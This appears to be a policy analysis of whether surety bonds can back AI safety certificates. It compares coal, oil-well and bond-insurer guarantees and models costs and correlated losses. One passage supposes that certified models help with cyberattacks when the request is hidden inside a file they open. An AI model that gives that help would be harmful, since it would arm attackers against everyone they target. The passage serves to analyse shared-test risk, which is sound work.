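Three of the largest coal companies, Peabody, Arch and Alpha, went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. Insurance Journal (2016) put their self-bonds at about $3.6 billion, based on securities filings, while GAO cites a federal estimate of about $2 billion. These self-bonds were the companies' own promises to pay, so they were worth least when the states needed them.

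In 2015, Wyoming ordered one company to replace a $411 million self-bond, but the company went bankrupt without doing so. The state let it keep mining with no valid guarantee, because a working mine was more likely to pay for its own cleanup than a closed one. In return, the state got priority over other creditors for $61 million, or 15% of the self-bond.

The outcome was better than that figure suggests. The company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order. Other bankrupt companies also had to provide safer guarantees before returning to business, and total self-bonds fell from $3.86 billion in mid-2016 to nearly $1 billion, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine ‘self-bonds’*. The states had leverage because these companies still had valuable coal to mine. Regulators would have little such leverage over an AI certifier that had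 just approved a disastrous system, because it would have little business left to protect.

Coal companies that insured themselves made similar promises to pay miners' black lung benefits. When such companies went bankrupt, a federal fund became responsible for about $865 million in benefits, according to a separate GAO study.

GAO recommended that Congress ban self-bonding. *Reclaiming Coal Mines*, by the advocacy group Virginia Conservation Network, reports that Virginia stopped accepting new self-bonds in 2014 but still counts old ones from A&G Coal, even though a senior company official said in November 2025 that the company was $41 million in debt. A certifier that backs its certificates only with its own reserves, as the ISO standard allows, is also self-bonding.

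An outside guarantor is safer, though it can also fail. Alabama held $760,000 of bonds from a surety that became insolvent, and by May 2017 had collected only $127,000. Alaska had collected nothing on a $150,000 bond from another failed surety.

#### Pools that all the mines depend on

West Virginia requires mines to post bonds of only $1,000 to $5,000 per acre and uses funds financed by a coal tax to cover cleanup costs beyond that. West Virginia University researchers report that the bonds and funds together hold $1.1 billion, or 31% to 48% of the estimated $2.3 billion to $3.6 billion the state would need if every mine defaulted. Historically, the bonds have paid only about 10% of the actual cleanup cost.

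When demand for coal falls, more companies go bankrupt and the tax meant to pay for their mines brings in less. One surety wrote 66.9% of the state's surety bonds, so its failure could leave many mines without a guarantee at once. After a company forfeited its bond, the median time before work started on the land was 67 months.

Virginia's pool was even more exposed to a single failure. Based on 2020 state data, Virginia Conservation Network says any one of the three most expensive self-bonded mines could have bankrupted the pool. The state hasn't raised the per-acre fee since 1991, and inflation has cut the fee's real value by about 58%.

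### Oil and gas wells on federal land

The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) requires a bond from companies that drill on federal land, so that taxpayers don't have to pay to plug their wells. It set the minimum amounts in the 1950s and 1960s and did not change them for over 60 years. A company could cover all its wells on one lease for $10,000, all its wells in a state for $25,000, or all its wells in the country for $150,000.

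GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019) found that the Bureau of Land Management held bonds averaging $2,122 per well in 2018. Plugging a well and restoring the site typically cost between about $20,000 and $145,000, so the average bond covered between 1.5% and 11% of the cost. Even if every well had cost only $20,000, 84% of the bonds would have been too small. A company that abandoned one of these low-cost wells lost $2,122 on average and avoided a bill of about $20,000.

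Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a budget watchdog, cites an estimate that federal and tribal land had at least 15,913 documented orphan wells by the end of 2021. At the Bureau of Land Management's average cleanup cost of $71,000 per well, cleaning them up would cost about $1.1 billion, more than five times the value of all the bonds the bureau held in 2018. The total depends heavily on whose count is used, since the bureau's own list had only 296 orphan wells in April 2019.

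In 2024, BLM raised the minimum bond to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state, and abolished nationwide bonds. The table compares the old and new minimums with the cost of cleaning up the average number of wells that GAO found under each kind of bond.

| Bond | Average number of wells | Cleanup at $71,000 per well | Share the old minimum covers | Share the 2024 minimum covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
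| One lease | 10 | $710,000 | 1.4% | 21% |
| One state | 49 | $3.5 million | 0.7% | 14% |

The increase was large but left most of the cost uncovered, and it may not last. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) has given companies until 22 June 2027 to meet the new statewide minimum (*BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*). In June 2026 it proposed going back to $10,000 and $25,000, with public comments open until 24 August. It is also considering bringing back nationwide bonds. BLM doesn't seem to have issued a final rule by early December, so the higher amounts are still in the regulations.

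The Bureau of Land Management (2026) argues that the higher minimums tie up too much capital and that many small operators can't get such bonds at a reasonable price. This is a fair concern, and small certifiers would have the same trouble. BLM also says it can raise the bond of any risky company after a review, but it already had that power when GAO found that 82% of bonds were at the minimum. A new review policy with deadlines may improve on this, though BLM accepts that lower minimums could weaken companies' incentive to clean up. Bolster (2026) reports in *Error in a Recent BLM Lease Sale Has Wyoming Residents Concerned* that ranchers in Wyoming have also complained about the cut.

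Bonds this small may deter harm better than they compensate for it. Boomhower found that even Texas's modest bonds led to fewer orphan wells. But the history of the federal minimums is a reason to worry about Congress writing a dollar amount into an AI law. If the law has no rule for updating the amount, inflation will slowly reduce the bond's real value, and the companies that pay for it will lobby against every increase.

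### The bond insurers in 2008

Two American companies, Ambac and MBIA, guaranteed bonds in the ordinary financial sense, meaning debts that investors trade. If the borrower missed a payment, the insurer would make it. The companies started in the 1970s with the debts of cities and states, which rarely default and seldom default at the same time. Later they also guaranteed securities built from thousands of home loans.

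At the end of 2007, the bond insurer Ambac guaranteed more than $500 billion of debt and had roughly $14 billion to pay claims, or about 3%. That would have been plenty to cover unrelated defaults by a few towns. But house prices fell across the country, and many homeowners stopped paying their mortgages at about the same time. Credit rating agencies had given top ratings to many mortgage securities, using models that treated a nationwide fall as very unlikely. The insurers missed the risk too, even though their own capital was at stake, because their models had much the same flaw.

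Ambac and MBIA both lost their top ratings in June 2008. This reduced the value of every guarantee they had sold, including those on the debt of cities that had never missed a payment. In 2010, Ambac's regulator in Wisconsin moved its worst policies into a separate account and halted claim payments on them. When payments resumed in 2012, claimants got 25 cents in cash for each dollar Ambac owed them. MBIA avoided bankruptcy, helped by a 2013 settlement with Bank of America, worth about $1.7 billion, over misdescribed home loans.

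### Why some guarantees paid and others didn't

The table compares these guarantees on four conditions. The last column gives the share of the loss that the money covered or would have covered.

| Guarantee | Amount kept up to date | Losses mostly unrelated | Outside guarantor | Clear claimant | Share covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal construction | Yes, set for each contract | Yes | Yes | Yes | Normally all, up to the contract price |
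| Land register, England and Wales | Yes, no fixed amount | Yes | The state itself | Yes | All of a valid claim |
| Coal, individual bonds | Partly | No | Usually | Yes | All in about 70% of known cases |
| Coal, West Virginia | No | No | Partly | Yes | 31% to 48% |
| Federal oil wells, 2018 | No | No | Usually | Yes | 1.5% to 11% |
| Ambac's worst policies | No | No | Yes | Yes | 25% in cash at first |

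An outside guarantor isn't enough, since Ambac was one and still failed. The guarantees that worked best also covered losses that were unrelated to one another, and their amounts kept up with the possible loss. A recession can bankrupt many builders at once, but even then each builder usually leaves behind a partly finished building and some unspent money, which reduce the guarantor's loss.

Every guarantee in the table, even those that failed, had the advantage of one clear claimant, either a regulator with a mine to restore or an investor with a missed payment. A bond behind an AI certificate might instead have thousands of claimants in several countries, many of whom would struggle to prove which system had hurt them.

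### What a billion-dollar bond would cost a certifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, property damage counts as catastrophic only above $1 billion, so fully compensating the victims of the smallest such disaster would take a bond of about $1 billion.

The Act's other threshold, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, is harder to price. When weighing safety rules in 2024, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13.7 million. At that value, 51 deaths come to roughly $700 million. Courts don't use this figure to set damages, so it is only a rough guide.

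The surety rates used earlier, 1% to 5% a year, are also typical for oil and gas bonds, according to the Western Organization of Resource Councils, an advocacy group. The table applies these rates to a certifier that charges $2 million for an audit.

| Bond | Yearly cost at 1% | Yearly cost at 5% | Compared with a $2 million fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $0.5 million | $2.5 million | A quarter of the fee to 1.25 times the fee |
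| $700 million | $7 million | $35 million | 3.5 to 17.5 times the fee |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $50 million | 5 to 25 times the fee |

A rate of 1% is probably too low for a certifier. If a surety loses about 20% of its premiums, a 1% rate makes sense only if it expects to pay out the full bond about once in 500 years, and a 5% rate about once in 100 years. In an earlier example, a careful certifier had a 1% chance of a harmful wrong certificate and claims succeeded half the time, so the surety would pay out once in 200 years. To earn its usual margin, it would have to charge about $24 million a year for the $1 billion bond, a rate of 2.4%. If the certifier were careless and the chance were 3%, the surety would have to charge about $73 million a year, or 7.3%, well above the 5% rate.

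Construction sureties can also expect to get some of their money back from the contractor. The certifier in the invented example has $10 million, so it could repay at most 1% of a $1 billion loss.

Few sureties could write a bond of this size alone. For bonds to the federal government, the Treasury normally limits a surety to 10% of its capital and surplus on any single bond, unless other companies share the risk. Under that rule, a surety would need $10 billion in capital and surplus to write a $1 billion bond by itself.

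The owner of a construction project who asks for a bond half the size may save less than half the premium. The National Academies report that construction sureties base the premium on the contract price rather than the size of the bond.

A rich developer could pay the certifier's premium. But the surety would then be relying on the developer's money, so it would be simpler to make the developer post the bond.

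### One flawed test, many wrong certificates

Certifiers have good reasons to use the same tests. Shared tests let customers compare results, and a standard may require particular ones. A certifier that could forfeit a bond for departing from a set procedure will also be reluctant to try other tests.

Suppose every certifier tests whether a model will help with cyberattacks by typing requests into a chat window. Someone then discovers that all the certified models will help if the request is hidden in a file they open. Every certificate was therefore wrong from the start. Once the trick is public, attackers can use it on all the models in the same week, so the losses arrive together.

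Suppose one surety backs 100 certificates for $10 million each, and each certificate has a 5% chance a year of leading to a full claim. If the claims are unrelated, the surety can expect an average of five a year, and there is a 99.6% chance of 11 or fewer in a year. If it sets aside $110 million, it can pay every claim in full in almost any year.

Now suppose all 100 certificates depend on one test, which has a 5% chance each year of failing for every system at once. The surety still averages five claims a year, but it will face none in 19 years out of 20 and 100 in the remaining year. It would then owe $1 billion, and its $110 million would cover only 11% of that.

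A surety might not notice the difference until it was too late. Under the second set of assumptions, there is a 60% chance of no claims for ten years. The business would then look safe and very profitable, much as guaranteeing mortgage securities did before 2007, and competitors would probably enter and cut premiums.

Having several certifiers doesn't reduce this risk if they all use the same test. A law could require each certifier to add at least one serious test of its own, and partly protect the certifier from claims about how it chose that test. The law could also limit the share of AI bonds that any one surety may write. West Virginia's legislative auditor suggested a similar limit for coal bonds.

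### Rich developers and small ones

How much victims need the certifier's money depends mostly on how much the developer has. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November 2026. A $1 billion loss would be less than 0.06% of that. A company can't spend its market value, and a disaster could destroy much of it, but a company of this size could almost certainly raise $1 billion.

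If the developer pays in full, a $50 million bond from the certifier adds nothing to what the victims eventually get. Some of them might be paid sooner, but the bond's main purpose is to make the certifier careful. Legislators could then choose the smallest bond that deters carelessness, even if it covers only 5% of the harm.

A bond can matter even when the developer is rich, because the developer may not be liable. If a court accepts the certificate as proof that the developer took reasonable care, the victims may get nothing from the developer. A bond that paid out because the certificate was wrong would then be the only money available to them.

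Small developers are different. Suppose a start-up with $5 million sells a certified agent built on another company's model, and the agent destroys customer records worth $40 million. Without a bond, the customers recover 12.5% of their losses. With a $10 million bond from the certifier, they recover 37.5%. That bond would cost $100,000 to $500,000 a year at the usual rates. A certifier that charges $2 million for an audit could afford that, but a start-up with $5 million would probably buy a much cheaper audit.

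The table compares these cases. It assumes that the developer is liable and that the bond pays in full.

| Developer | Harm | Developer pays | Certifier's bond pays | Victims go without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very rich | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| The invented example, $50 million bond | $600 million | $150 million | $50 million | $400 million |
| Start-up, $10 million bond | $40 million | $5 million | $10 million | $25 million |
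| Start-up, $10 million bond | $1 billion | $5 million | $10 million | $985 million |

The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would require an IVO only for the richest developers, whose victims least need a certifier's money. A wider group would have to hire an ordinary auditor, including any frontier developer that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A company near the bottom of that range may have spent most of its investors' money, so its victims could need the auditor's bond. The start-up in the example would be outside both groups and would get a certificate only if its customers asked for one.

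For the worst disasters, neither the bond nor the developer's assets would cover the damage. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes helping someone make a biological weapon. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion, around nine times what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading. A $1 billion bond would pay about $3 per American. Catastrophe bonds or a pool like the one for nuclear accidents might add some billions of dollars.
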